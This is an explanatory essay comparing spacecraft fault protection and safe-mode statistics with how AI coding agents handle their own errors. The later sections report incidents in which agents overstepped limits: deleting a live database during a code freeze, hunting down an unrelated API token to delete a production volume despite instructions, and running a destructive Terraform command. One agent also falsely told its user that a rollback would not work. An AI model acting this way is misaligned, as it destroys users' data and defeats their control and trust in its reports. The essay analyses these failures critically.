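| Lunar Trailblazer | Wrong array setting in permanent memory | Loaded it again |
| Spirit | Too many file entries in flash | Filled the memory again |
| Deep Impact (probable) | Date beyond the clock's range | Left the date unchanged |
| STEREO-B | Sun about to block commands | Led to the use of a worn gyroscope |

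The known starting state also helps people on the ground. After losing contact with STEREO-B, controllers deliberately stopped sending commands for three days so that the timer would restart the spacecraft again. NASA (2014) explains that this would put it in the "best known state" for their next attempts to regain contact.

Software usually can't tell beforehand where the cause lies, but a failed restart is itself evidence. Suppose that 90% of faults are temporary, that a restart cures 95% of those, and that it never cures the others (invented figures). After one failed restart, the chance that the fault is temporary is

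(0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1) ≈ 31%

After two failures it is about 2%:

| Restarts that have failed | Chance that the fault is temporary | Chance that the next restart works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 86% |
| 1 | 31% | 29% |
| 2 | 2% | 2% |

The first restart is likely to help, and a second may still be worthwhile. From the third onwards, the software should change something. After the April 2004 update, for example, Spirit's software responded to repeated restarts by starting in a reduced mode that didn't use flash memory. This approach works only if the restart count survives each restart and the reduced mode doesn't depend on the data that may be causing the fault.

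The figures assume that a restart does no harm. On a spacecraft in free flight, a restart interrupts attitude control and may switch off a working sensor, so even the first restart needs a good reason. STEREO-B's timer triggered a restart only because no commands had arrived, and the team knew in advance why none would.

### Making a repair survive the next restart

Trailblazer's experience suggests writing every repair to permanent memory immediately, but keeping a repair only in temporary memory lets a restart undo it if it is bad. The damage from Mars Global Surveyor's misdirected correction, by contrast, stayed in memory for five months.

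STEREO-A's operators used both approaches in the weeks after they lost its twin. On 22 October 2014, they loaded the new rule for simultaneous sensor failures into both temporary and permanent memory (NASA, 2014). The spacecraft needed that rule immediately after a restart, so a temporary copy alone would have been of little use. On 21 October, they had loaded a less urgent change, to how the spacecraft played back recorded data, into temporary memory. They copied it to permanent memory four weeks later, on 18 November (NASA, *STEREO MOC Status Report*, 2014).

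Waiting to save a new setting to permanent memory is reasonable if the spacecraft can survive a return to the old one. Trailblazer could not survive many such returns, because the old setting cut off its power and more restarts were likely as long as the threshold was wrong. The team therefore had to save the corrected array setting to permanent memory before the next restart, with little time to check it.

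## When is acting alone better than waiting for a person?

Safe-mode statistics weigh against the conclusion that fault protection does more harm than good, although the accidents described so far suggest it. Requiring a person to confirm each response would have prevented some of those losses, but controllers have also lost control of a spacecraft by overruling a correct alarm.

### How often spacecraft enter safe mode

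In 2018, Travis Imken and colleagues presented a database of safe-mode entries, which Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019) analysed further in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*. It contains 240 entries by 21 interplanetary spacecraft, starting with the Jupiter orbiter Galileo, launched in 1989. Curves fitted to the data give these figures:

- average time between entries: 245 days
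- chance that the next entry comes within 400 days: about 80%
- average recovery time: about 56 hours
- chance of recovery within 72 hours: 72% to 75%, depending on the curve

On these averages, a spacecraft spends about 1% of its time recovering from safe mode. Most recoveries take no more than a few days, but in the best-fitting curve about 5% belong to a separate group that takes around nine days.

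Safe-mode entries also come in clusters. The fitted chance of another entry within t days is

1 − exp(−(t ÷ 228)^0.867)

which gives 16% for the first 30 days. If entries came at a constant rate with the same average, the figure would be 12%. Incomplete repairs could explain the difference. But the database also mixes troublesome spacecraft with reliable ones, and that alone would produce the same pattern.

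Fault protection contributed to the loss of two of the 21 spacecraft, Mars Global Surveyor and (probably) Deep Impact. It did more good than harm if at least three of the other entries, or about 1 in 80, prevented a loss. That seems likely, because the causes in the database include hardware failures and the space environment as well as mistakes in software and operations. But we can't prove it from the database, because nobody can fly the same missions again without safe mode.

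The sample also leaves out some of the worst cases, including Mars Observer, NEAR and STEREO-B. For three Mars landers and one Mars orbiter that failed, it covers only the flight to Mars, so it includes no landings, when a needless response is most dangerous. Some recovery times are missing, and Pujari and colleagues treat all entries as comparable.

Newer work hasn't replaced these figures. *Initial Guess Generation for Low-Thrust Trajectory Design with Robustness to Missed-Thrust-Events* (2025), which covers planning routes that can tolerate an engine outage, still uses the 2018 distributions. *Statistical Reliability Estimation of Deep Space Satellites and Launch Vehicles* (Grile, Wagenblast and Bettinger, 2025) finds that deep-space satellites became more reliable between 1958 and 2022. Better parts and more testing could explain this as easily as better fault protection.

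### New Horizons: an overload ten days before Pluto

On 4 July 2015, NASA's New Horizons probe was ten days from Pluto, which it would pass only once. Its main computer was compressing old observations while writing the flyby commands to flash memory, and the two jobs together overloaded the processor. Fault protection switched to the backup computer, put the probe in safe mode and began transmitting to Earth, according to Lakdawalla's notes from NASA's briefing (*New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*, 2015).

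The Planetary Society's *New Horizons enters safe mode 10 days before Pluto flyby* reports that controllers lost contact at 1:54 p.m. Eastern time and regained it at 3:15. Signals took about four and a half hours each way, so the probe had finished its response before anyone on Earth knew there was a problem. NASA found a timing flaw in the commands but no hardware or software fault.

The probe lost 30 of the 496 observations planned from 4 July to the end of the flyby. That is 6% of the observations but, according to a statement reposted by the Vatican Observatory, less than 1% of the expected science, because the probe was still far from Pluto. Part of the loss was deliberate, since Alan Stern, who led the mission, gave up the remaining observations before the flyby so that the team could concentrate on loading the flyby commands.

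The overload was real, and the switch worked because the backup computer was not doing the same two jobs. It is less certain that fault protection saved the mission. If the main computer had simply stopped, controllers would have had ten days to restart it, provided it could still receive commands.

During the flyby there would have been no such margin, and asking Earth for permission would have taken about nine hours, so the designers ruled out safe mode for that period. In what they called encounter mode, the computer would restart and return to its list of observations in about seven minutes. They scheduled each of the most important observations twice, at least seven minutes apart, so that one restart could not make the spacecraft miss both.

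### Why failures are easier to find than successes

A successful fault-protection response usually gets only a few paragraphs, whereas an inquiry into a lost spacecraft may spend months reconstructing events second by second. JPL's *Engineers Assessing Cassini Spacecraft* is a short notice about Cassini's second safe-mode entry in more than six years at Saturn. Southwest Research Institute's *NASA's Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode* takes a couple of sentences to cover four safe-mode entries by the Jupiter orbiter Juno, which recovered fully each time.

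This difference can badly distort a collection of cases. Suppose fault protection responds 1,000 times and 10 of those responses lose the spacecraft (invented figures). Every loss leads to a public report, but only 1 in 100 of the other 990 responses is described in detail. The published cases are 10 losses and about 10 successes, so fault protection seems to fail half the time when it fails 1% of the time.

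The bias can also favor fault protection. A spacecraft that enters safe mode needlessly and recovers in two days looks like a success, even though it would have been better off without the response. Agencies often report that a spacecraft behaved exactly as designed, but this doesn't show that the response helped, since the rules that prolonged NEAR's recovery also largely worked as designed.

Some events are hard to classify as a success or a failure of acting alone. On 21 November 2026, the European-Japanese probe BepiColombo fired its thrusters to enter orbit around Mercury. *Distant Spacecraft Near Mercury Hit by Outage* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a software problem cut the burn short at about 77% of the planned change in velocity. Mercury's gravity captured the probe anyway. After a scheduled gap in contact, controllers found it in safe mode, which had kept it healthy until they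 could investigate.

### SOHO: the controllers who switched off the good gyroscope

SOHO, a Sun observatory run jointly by ESA and NASA, orbits about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, so a signal takes only five seconds to reach it. On 25 June 1998, its controllers lost contact with it after trying for more than five hours to return it to normal operation. The joint NASA/ESA investigation board (1998) concluded that nothing on the spacecraft had failed.

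SOHO normally kept one axis pointed at the Sun and used three gyroscopes to measure its roll about that axis:

| Gyroscope | Purpose | State on 24 June |
|---|---|---|
| A | Measures roll in safe mode | Switched off to reduce wear |
| B | Detects excessive roll | On, but at the wrong sensitivity |
| C | Measures roll for the control computer | On |

The software should have switched A back on whenever safe mode began. But someone had modified a ground procedure and left out the command that enabled this function. Another procedure left B on its high setting. The rest followed overnight, in Universal Time:

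1. At 23:16, B showed 20 times the real roll rate and triggered safe mode. This was a false alarm.
2. Controllers corrected B's setting but did not notice that A was off. Three hours later, they put SOHO into the first recovery mode, which also used A.
3. The software subtracted A's usual bias from its reading of zero and calculated a slow roll that did not exist. After about 15 minutes it fired the thrusters to correct this. A still read zero, so the software saw no improvement.
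4. At 02:35, less than a minute after the firing began, the roll was fast enough for B to trigger safe mode again. This time the alarm was correct.
5. Controllers saw that A showed no roll and B did. They decided that B was faulty and switched it off at 03:53.
6. They tried the same recovery again, and SOHO rolled faster and faster. At 04:38 it was more than 5 degrees off the Sun and entered safe mode a third time, but safe mode couldn't stop the roll without A.
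7. The signal disappeared shortly before 04:44.

The bias was about 0.58 degrees per hour, so the software reacted to an imaginary error of only about 0.15 degrees after 15 minutes. Unlike Hitomi's, this bias was ordinary, but the gyroscope was switched off.

NASA/ESA state that checking whether A was spinning, at any time in those five hours, would have prevented the accident. The operations script told controllers to do this and to examine three sets of readings that the onboard computer had saved just before safe mode began, which would have made the problem obvious. They did neither. After the first alarm, they had moved to the old control centre, which couldn't display the saved readings conveniently, a defect reported in 1994.

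Even without the saved data, gyroscope A's reading was implausible. A gyroscope that still shows exactly zero after the roll thrusters have fired is probably not working. The Sun sensor readings were also changing in a way that was inconsistent with zero roll.

The team was also supposed to convene a review board of managers and senior engineers to confirm the fault before declaring an important component faulty, but it didn't. It also made little use of the 48 hours or more that SOHO's safe mode was designed to provide. That time was no longer guaranteed with gyro A switched off, but the spacecraft had stayed pointed at the Sun for three hours after the first alarm, and checking gyro A would have taken much less time than that.

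The controllers hurried because they had a crowded schedule of manoeuvres and wanted to resume observations. One of the two people who knew the design best was also dealing with a simulator problem and a request from an instrument team. In March, a similar shortcut had caused a second safe-mode entry but no lasting damage, and the board believes this gave the team false confidence.

Human confirmation therefore failed on SOHO under unusually good conditions. Controllers did not turn the spacecraft back to the Sun until 16 September, according to ESA's *SOHO pointing at the Sun again* (1998).

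### INTEGRAL: steering by video call

INTEGRAL, an ESA gamma-ray observatory launched in 2002, lost the use of its thrusters in 2020, probably because fuel was trapped in the tanks and gas bubbles had entered the lines. Engineers learned to manage without thrusters by turning the spacecraft so that sunlight pressure slowed its reaction wheels. But its safe mode was built into the hardware and still relied on the thrusters.

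On 22 September 2021, a charged particle switched off one of INTEGRAL's reaction wheels. The spacecraft began to turn and entered safe mode, which controlled it briefly before the thrusters failed. Chapman, Southworth and Martin (2023), in *INTEGRAL operations and mission rescue without thrusters*, write that the normal recovery procedure also failed, and the spacecraft began to tumble.

ESA's *Three hours to save Integral* (2021) reports a rotation of about 17 degrees per minute. The solar panels faced the Sun only for short periods, and data arrived in fragments. Controllers first estimated that the battery would last three hours. They extended this to more than six by switching off instruments and other equipment.

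Meanwhile, engineers at ESA and Airbus, which had developed the control system, worked out a rescue by video call. They blocked the thrusters and selected a control mode that allowed them to set the wheel speeds directly. The method relied on conservation of angular momentum. For a single axis:

change in spacecraft rotation = −(change in wheel momentum) ÷ (spacecraft's moment of inertia)

If the spacecraft's moment of inertia were 5,000 kilogram square metres (an invented figure), the wheels would have to absorb about 25 newton-metre-seconds of angular momentum to stop a rotation of 17 degrees per minute (0.0049 radians per second).

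Three wheels were already near their maximum speed. The engineers noticed that spinning up the fourth, a spare, would balance most of the other three's momentum. This slowed the tumbling and let them stop all four wheels, so they could use the wheels to steer. Airbus then calculated wheel speeds and sent them to the controllers in the chat window. After some hours of trial and error, the team used its planning software to design a complete turn and commanded it in steps two minutes apart. The Sun came back into the sensor's view, and the onboard software resumed control.

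Earlier preparation made this possible. After the thrusters failed, engineers had adjusted one of the wheel-based control modes to handle a wider range of starting conditions, and this mode finally stabilised the spacecraft. They had also begun leaving the gyroscopes on to prepare for an unfinished software update. Under the original practice, the gyroscopes would normally have been off, and controllers would have had much less information about the tumbling.

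The next day INTEGRAL started rotating again, probably because Earth had blocked its star tracker's view and the software handled this badly. Controllers repeated the procedure in a couple of hours.

### When does a person help?

SOHO's controllers had almost five and a half hours between the first alarm and the loss of signal. INTEGRAL's had about the same, with a worse link and a tumbling spacecraft. Time was necessary in both cases, but it doesn't explain the different results. A person is likely to improve on an automatic response only if four conditions hold:

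- there is enough time before irreversible harm
- the radio link works for long enough to receive data and send commands
- the telemetry shows the cause, and someone reads it
- people know something that the software doesn't

A poor link matters less if the spacecraft is safe in the meantime. In July 2025, ESA lost contact with Juice, a Jupiter probe on its way to a Venus flyby. An automatic reset would have come within two weeks, but waiting for it would have delayed preparations for the flyby. ESA's *Juice team resolves anomaly on approach to Venus* describes how controllers sent commands without receiving any data, waiting 22 minutes after each one for a possible reply. Six attempts to turn the antenna failed, but after almost 20 hours, well before the automatic reset was due, a command switched on the amplifier for the radio signal.

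The conditions can be combined in a simple comparison. Let s be the chance that the software chooses the right response, h the chance that people do, and w the chance that the spacecraft is lost while it waits for them. If a wrong response also loses the spacecraft, waiting is better when

(1 − w) × h > s

Suppose the software is right 90% of the time and people are right 99% of the time (invented figures). Waiting is then better only if the risk of waiting, w, is below about 9%. If rushing lowers people's accuracy to 85%, the software should act alone even when waiting carries no risk.

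| Case | Time before irreversible harm | Working link | Cause visible in telemetry | Could a person help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiaparelli | About 90 seconds | Too slow | Irrelevant | No |
| Hakuto-R Mission 1 | Minutes | Yes | Partly | Possibly |
| Hitomi | About 6 hours | 38 minutes in total | Yes, but nobody read it | Yes |
| Lewis | Hours | None for 7 hours | Battery drain only | Perhaps |
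| Mars Global Surveyor | About 12 hours | No | Partly, before the link failed | No |
| Challenger, STS-51F | Seconds | Yes | Yes | Probably did |
| Starliner | Enough to test thrusters | Yes | Partly | Did |
| Lunar Trailblazer | About a day | Intermittent | Partly | Yes, but acted too late |
| SOHO | Over 5 hours | Yes | Yes, but nobody checked | Did harm |
| INTEGRAL | About 6 hours | Intermittent | Yes | Did |

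Hakuto-R is the least clear-cut case. A signal from the Moon takes only 1.3 seconds to reach Earth, and controllers with a map could have recognised the crater rim. But they would also have needed a command to make the software use the rangefinder again, and they would have had to decide very quickly whether to send it.

Human confirmation could therefore have prevented some of the losses, but the table can't be used to calculate a success rate because it includes only cases serious enough to be written up. It also doesn't show how people's knowledge changes over time. On INTEGRAL, the team turned what it had learned into software. Engineers first automated the rescue on the ground, which protected the spacecraft for most of each orbit but not during gaps in contact, so they moved the procedure on board.

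ESA's *Safe at last* reports that the team disabled the old safe mode and tested the new one in March 2023. Controllers turned INTEGRAL away from the Sun in four directions, and the software brought it back on its own every time, using a different set of three wheels for each test. The people INTEGRAL had depended on in 2021 had given it a way to recover from the same fault without waiting for them.

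## How do AI agents handle their own errors?

INTEGRAL's new safe mode carried out a rescue that engineers had planned in advance. In May 1999, NASA had tried more ambitious software on Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology. This AI system, the Remote Agent, worked out its own repairs. It handled the faults its team simulated, but a timing error in its own code halted it within a day.

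Today's AI agents use large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to generate text, code and commands. These agents can attempt repairs that nobody has programmed, even on systems nobody has modelled for them. In several incidents since July 2025, an agent encountered a minor error and then destroyed data that the error had not affected.

### Remote Agent: a deadlock that testing missed

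*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, describes three main programs. A planner turned the operators' goals into a timed plan. An executive carried out the plan by sending commands and checking their results. Livingstone, the diagnosis program, compared events on board with a model of the spacecraft, deduced the state of the equipment, and recommended a recovery action.

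Unlike ordinary fault protection, the Remote Agent could also change its plan. At one point the plan required the camera to be off, and the team simulated a switch stuck in the "on" position, a fault indistinguishable to the software from a real one. When the executive couldn't turn the camera off, the planner produced a new plan that left it on.

The experiment began at 11:04 on a Monday morning, California time. Around seven the next morning, the team noticed that the agent had not ordered the ion engine to stop as planned. The spacecraft and most of the agent were healthy, but two tasks inside the executive were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send.

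NASA had seen this kind of error before. In 1997, a team at its Ames Research Center analysed another part of the executive and found a flaw with the same structure. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, describe how it arises:

1. A task checks whether anything new has happened. Nothing has, so it prepares to sleep until the next signal.
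2. Before it falls asleep, something does happen, and the signal goes out.
3. The task goes to sleep anyway and misses the signal.

The fix is to prevent any interruption between the check and the sleep, but nobody had applied it to the code that failed in flight.

The deadlock had not occurred in thousands of ground runs, or in more than 300 hours of testing on JPL's flight testbed. As with TOMS-EP's safe mode, a clean record could not rule out a flaw. A deadlock with a 1 in 1,000 chance per run has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 3,000 runs. Conditions in flight may also have made the timing that triggered the deadlock more likely than on the ground.

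The Ames team had used a model checker, a tool that works through every possible order of events in a simplified version of a program. Writing the simplified version took 12 person-weeks, and checking it took about one more. The checker found five errors, and the developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them.

The Remote Agent's team soon wrote a patch for the deadlock, but the Deep Space 1 managers declined to install it because it had not been tested enough. They judged a second deadlock very unlikely and let the original code run a new six-hour plan on the Friday, with a contingency procedure ready. During that run, supporting software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state. The agent stopped the engine's start-up sequence instead of assuming the command had worked, and still completed the experiment's remaining objectives.

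Livingstone could diagnose a stuck switch because its models described the spacecraft. Those models didn't describe the agent's own program, so people on the ground had to notice when a task in the executive got stuck. They could also switch the whole agent off with one command, and so could the spacecraft's ordinary fault protection.

### Files moved into a folder that wasn't there

In July 2025, Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that runs commands on a user's computer, continued after an error that would have made the Remote Agent stop. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, had asked it to move his files into a new folder, but the command to create the folder apparently failed. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, the agent proceeded as if the folder existed, and the moves overwrote all but one of the files.

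The files were probably overwritten. If a computer is told to move a file to a folder that doesn't exist, it may treat the folder's name as a new name for the file. Each later move then replaces the file that the previous move renamed. Listing the new folder's contents before the first move would have shown that the folder didn't exist.

The claim that the folder command failed is partly the agent's own inference. In its reply, quoted by Slashdot, the agent said the command "likely failed silently". Gupta also published what he says is the full record of the session. In any case, the agent did not react to the first error until the files were gone, so the loss was not caused by a bad repair.

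### A deletion during a code freeze

The same month, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was trying it out. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the system, and had told the agent not to change anything else without permission. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*.

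The first error seems to have been a set of database queries that returned nothing. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent, when questioned, blamed its unauthorised commands on panic over the empty results. An empty result can mean that the data is missing, that the query is wrong, or that the query went to the wrong database. The published replies do not show that the agent tried to find out which had happened.

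The agent then told Lemkin that rolling back the database would not restore the data. He tried it anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he could have lost the data permanently.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said the company would separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a planning-only mode for the agent. NDTV reports that Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem.

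### A test problem that ended in production

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for their bookings. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had a coding agent working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

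1. The agent found that some login credentials didn't match.
2. To fix this, it chose to delete a volume, a virtual disk at the hosting company Railway.
3. It lacked the authority, so it searched for an API token, a digital key that lets a program send commands to a service. It found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, without knowing that it could also delete volumes.
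4. It sent one command. Nine seconds later, the production database was gone, and the backups seemed to be gone too.

The credential mismatch was a real fault, but the agent acted as if the volume belonged only to the test system. According to the explanation it generated afterwards, it had guessed this without checking whether the two environments shared the volume or reading Railway's documentation. It also had not asked Crane, although it had been instructed not to run destructive commands without a request.

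In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account and confirms the command and the token. Railway recovered all the data, although Crane could at first restore only a three-month-old backup. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the older route that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that route.

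Crane wrote that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab disagrees and lists several kinds with narrower powers, but concedes that the website did not make it obvious which one to choose.

### The list that changed during the clean-up

Two months earlier, Alexey Grigorev had lost the system behind DataTalks.Club, an online course platform. He describes this in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata. Anthropic's agent Claude Code was running Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud equipment and records everything it manages in a state file.

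Grigorev had just changed computers and left the list on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated all the existing equipment as missing and began to create it again. The number of new items surprised Grigorev, who stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

While the agent was deleting them one by one, he copied the old list to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two. The agent unpacked the old list and replaced the current one with it. It then switched to a Terraform command that deletes everything on the list, saying this would be "cleaner and simpler". The old list described the production system, so the command deleted that system, including the database with two and a half years of coursework.

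Grigorev was watching and let the command run because it seemed logical to use Terraform to remove what Terraform had created. That reasoning would have been sound if the list had still contained only the duplicates. Terraform can show what it is about to delete and wait for approval, but the command that did the damage was set to skip the approval step.

Amazon's cloud division found a backup that Grigorev could not see and restored the database 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev accepts the blame for relying too much on the agent. Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment when Nolan (2026) published *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*.

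In each of these cases the agent's commands did what such commands normally do, but to something other than what it expected:

| Incident | Treated as true | Actually true | Check that was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | The new folder existed | It probably did not | List the folder |
| Replit | Unclear | The live data was intact | Ask first, as instructed |
| PocketOS | The volume was for tests only | It held production data | Look up what used the volume |
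| DataTalks.Club | The list held only duplicates | It held the production system | Read the list before deleting |

Schiaparelli's software likewise gave a working command on the basis of a wrong altitude.

### What Amazon disputes about Kiro

In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud service failed after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Reuters, summarising a Financial Times report, says the interruption lasted 13 hours and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

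Amazon blames misconfigured access controls and says any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem. It says the failure affected only a cloud cost-tracking service in one region and that no customer asked about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. The company has since required a second person's review for access to production systems.

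The two accounts can both be right on the main point, because the permissions can explain how Kiro was able to delete the environment even if Kiro chose to do it. But the incident is weak evidence about self-repair. Neither side has said what Kiro was trying to fix, so nobody outside Amazon can tell whether the deletion was a bad response to an error or part of a planned change.

These incidents don't give a failure rate either, because nobody has published how many repairs agents have attempted. Five losses would mean a rate of 1 in 20 if agents had attempted 100 repairs, and 1 in 2 million if they had attempted 10 million. Users also rarely write about repairs that work, and the spacecraft record has the same bias. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but testing that would require counts for work done with and without them.

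### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

Much of what people know about these incidents comes from the agents' own explanations. Crane presents the PocketOS agent's explanation as a written confession. It fits the facts that Railway confirmed, but a language model can generate a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the process that led to the action. Replit's agent was wrong even about whether a rollback would work, which was easy to test.

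*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) examines explanations like these from six leading models that were asked to pick the answer a 17-year-old had written. It compares each model's explanation of its mistake with that model's accuracy and confidence in separate sessions, and finds that they do not always match. A model that explains an error well may therefore still repeat it.

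An investigator can rely more on records the model did not write than on those it wrote. The command log at PocketOS shows what the agent deleted, and Terraform's list shows why the wrong equipment disappeared. Why the agent chose those actions is much less certain.

### Can a model detect its own mistakes?

Language models can sometimes correct their own errors. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had models answer a question, verify the answer and then correct it, with no outside help. The models answered general-knowledge questions and judged whether one sentence follows from another. The study used Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which are much smaller than the leading models.

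The study tests two explanations of how self-checking could work. In the simpler one, a model's confidence comes from the same signal that produced its answer. Suppose the model scores answer A at 0.6, B at 0.3 and C at 0.1, and chooses A. If it then checks A against the same scores, A still ranks highest. The model can have low confidence in A, but this check can never rank another answer above it.

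The other explanation adds a second signal, partly independent of the first, that evaluates the answer after the model has committed to it. This signal can favour B even though the model chose A. The results support the second explanation:

- The confidence that a model stated in words predicted whether it would detect an error far better than the probabilities it had assigned to the words of its answer.
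- A pattern of activity inside the model improved the prediction further.
- The same internal pattern predicted which errors the model could correct, which nothing in its visible behaviour did.

The last result matters for agents because a model can detect an error without being able to fix it, and its output doesn't reveal whether it can. Software that reads the model's internal activity might be able to determine when to let it try again and when to call for help, although a result from trivia questions may not hold for tasks like repairing a damaged database.

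*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates self-correction into detecting, locating and correcting an error. Without outside help, the weaker models corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times as large a share of their errors as the strongest did. The paper suggests this is because strong models make few mistakes that are easy to fix. Some of the models tested, including GPT-3.5, are old, so the exact ratio may not hold for current ones.

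The explanation is plausible, and it doesn't make the weaker model the better choice. Suppose any model can repair 80% of its shallow errors and 10% of its deep ones (invented figures, for 100 questions):

| Model | Shallow errors | Deep errors | Share repaired | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 25 | 15 | 54% | 18.5 |
| Stronger | 4 | 8 | 33% | 8 |

The weaker model corrects 1.6 times as large a share of its errors as the stronger model does, but still ends up with more than twice as many errors. Most of the errors that remain in the stronger model's work can't be found by having it check again.

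Researchers were more pessimistic a few years ago. Huang, Chen and colleagues claimed in the title of a well-known 2023 paper that language models "cannot self-correct reasoning yet". The newer results make that claim too sweeping, but the review of the field in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* still describes self-correction as limited when a model gets no outside feedback.

### When a second look makes things worse

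A model that reviews its own work can also make correct answers wrong. *CyberCorrect* (2026) treats self-correction as a control loop, like the one that keeps a spacecraft pointed at a star. The paper measures how often corrections settle on a right answer, how often they overshoot and make the output worse, and how often they swing back and forth. It also criticises existing methods for having no way to restore an earlier, better version after a bad correction.

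Whether a review helps depends on how good the work already is. Let a be the share of answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that a review repairs, and d the share of right answers that it damages. After the review, the share of right answers is

a × (1 − d) + (1 − a) × r

With r = 30% and d = 5% (invented figures):

| Right before the review | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Right after the review |
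|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 in 100 | 2.5 in 100 | 62.5% |
| 90% | 3 in 100 | 4.5 in 100 | 88.5% |
| 99% | 0.3 in 100 | 5 in 100 | 94.4% |

The same review helps a poor model and harms a good one, because a good model has many right answers to spoil and few wrong ones to repair. If the model reviews its work repeatedly at these rates, its accuracy approaches r ÷ (r + d), or about 86%, whatever its starting accuracy, where r is the share of wrong answers it repairs in each review and d is the share of right answers it spoils. Similarly, a fault monitor on a reliable engine has few real faults to catch and many chances to raise a false alarm.

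Changing a right answer to a wrong one on a quiz loses one point, but an agent's bad correction can do much more harm than the error it was meant to fix. This happened at PocketOS, where the original error, a credential mismatch in a test system, had harmed no customer.

### How much does outside feedback help?

An agent that writes code can run it against a set of tests. Unlike a review by the model alone, the tests pass most correct code and catch some errors that the model can't find.

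Suppose an agent's proposed fix is right 30% of the time, and the tests accept every right fix and 20% of the wrong ones (again invented). If the agent keeps trying until a fix passes, the chance that the accepted fix is right is

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 68%

That is more than twice as good as accepting the first attempt. Raising the figure further requires better tests, not more attempts, because the search stops at the first fix that passes, even if that fix is wrong.

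Flawed code often passes real tests. Nolan cites a study by METR, which evaluates AI systems, of coding solutions that had passed a prominent industry test. Human reviewers would have rejected half of them for inadequate quality, though some of those may have worked and merely been badly written.

An agent can check the result of every command it runs. One missed failure was apparently enough to make Gemini CLI go wrong. Suppose a task takes 100 commands and each has a 1% chance of failing without an error message. The chance of at least one such failure is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the agent checks every result and catches 95% of these failures, the chance of missing at least one falls to about 5%.

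Recovery after a detected failure is harder to judge. Abdelwahab writes that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. Railway sees many agents at work, but it gives no figures and had just explained a deletion on its own platform. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* mentions recent work by Kaddour and colleagues that extends earlier findings of overconfidence to tasks with many steps. Overconfidence would explain why an agent keeps going, since it has little reason to stop if it is too sure of its diagnosis.

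### A checker with the same fault

When an agent checks its own work, it often relies on the same beliefs it used to do the work. If the PocketOS agent had asked itself whether it was safe to delete a test volume, it might well have answered yes, because the question repeats the mistaken premise that the volume was only for tests.

Written rules have the same weakness if only the agent applies them. PocketOS's agent had instructions against destructive commands, and Replit's had been told about the freeze. In both cases, the model that generated the command also had to recognise that the rule forbade it. Crane concludes that such instructions are advice, and that the systems receiving the commands have to enforce the limits.

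The cost of a shared belief is easy to calculate. Suppose 40 of an agent's 1,000 actions are wrong, and a checker misses 10% of the errors it is able to see. If half the errors come from a belief that the checker shares, it misses all of those:

| Checker | Wrong actions that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| One, sharing no beliefs with the agent | 4 |
| One, sharing the cause of half the errors | 22 |
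| Two, both sharing the cause of half the errors | 20 |

This is a common-cause failure, like that of Ariane 5's two inertial units, so adding a second checker of the same kind hardly helps. The same failure can occur with tests. If the coding agent writes its own tests and misunderstands the task in the same way in both the fix and the tests, the tests may accept 80% of its wrong fixes instead of 20%. The chance that an accepted fix is right then drops from 68% to 35%, which is barely better than with no tests.

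A checker can be partly independent without being a different model. The second signal that Kumaran and colleagues found comes from the same model as the answer, and it still catches some errors. But both signals depend on what the model has learned and on the information in its context. If a document gives the wrong purpose for a volume, neither signal is likely to catch the mistake.

The Remote Agent offers better evidence for a separate checker, although in that case people were checking a program. The Ames team had not written the code, and its method did not depend on a developer thinking of the right test. The team found errors that the developers would probably have missed. After the deadlock in flight, an Ames group that had no contact with the people debugging it soon found the same error. But the 1997 analysis covered only part of the executive, so the independent team could not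 find faults in the rest.

The case for a separate checker is more indirect for language models. Outside feedback helps, and a separate checker can provide it, but a second model that has learned from similar text and reads the same files may share many of the first one's mistakes. To find out how much the second model helps, we would have to measure how often the two are wrong about the same thing, rather than how often each is wrong on its own.

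Grigorev checked the DataTalks.Club agent twice but caught only the first error. He recognized it because he knew that the equipment already existed, which Terraform couldn't show because its list was missing. By the second check, the agent had replaced the list without his knowledge, so he had only the agent's explanation to judge by.

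## Which design rules follow for AI agents that correct themselves?

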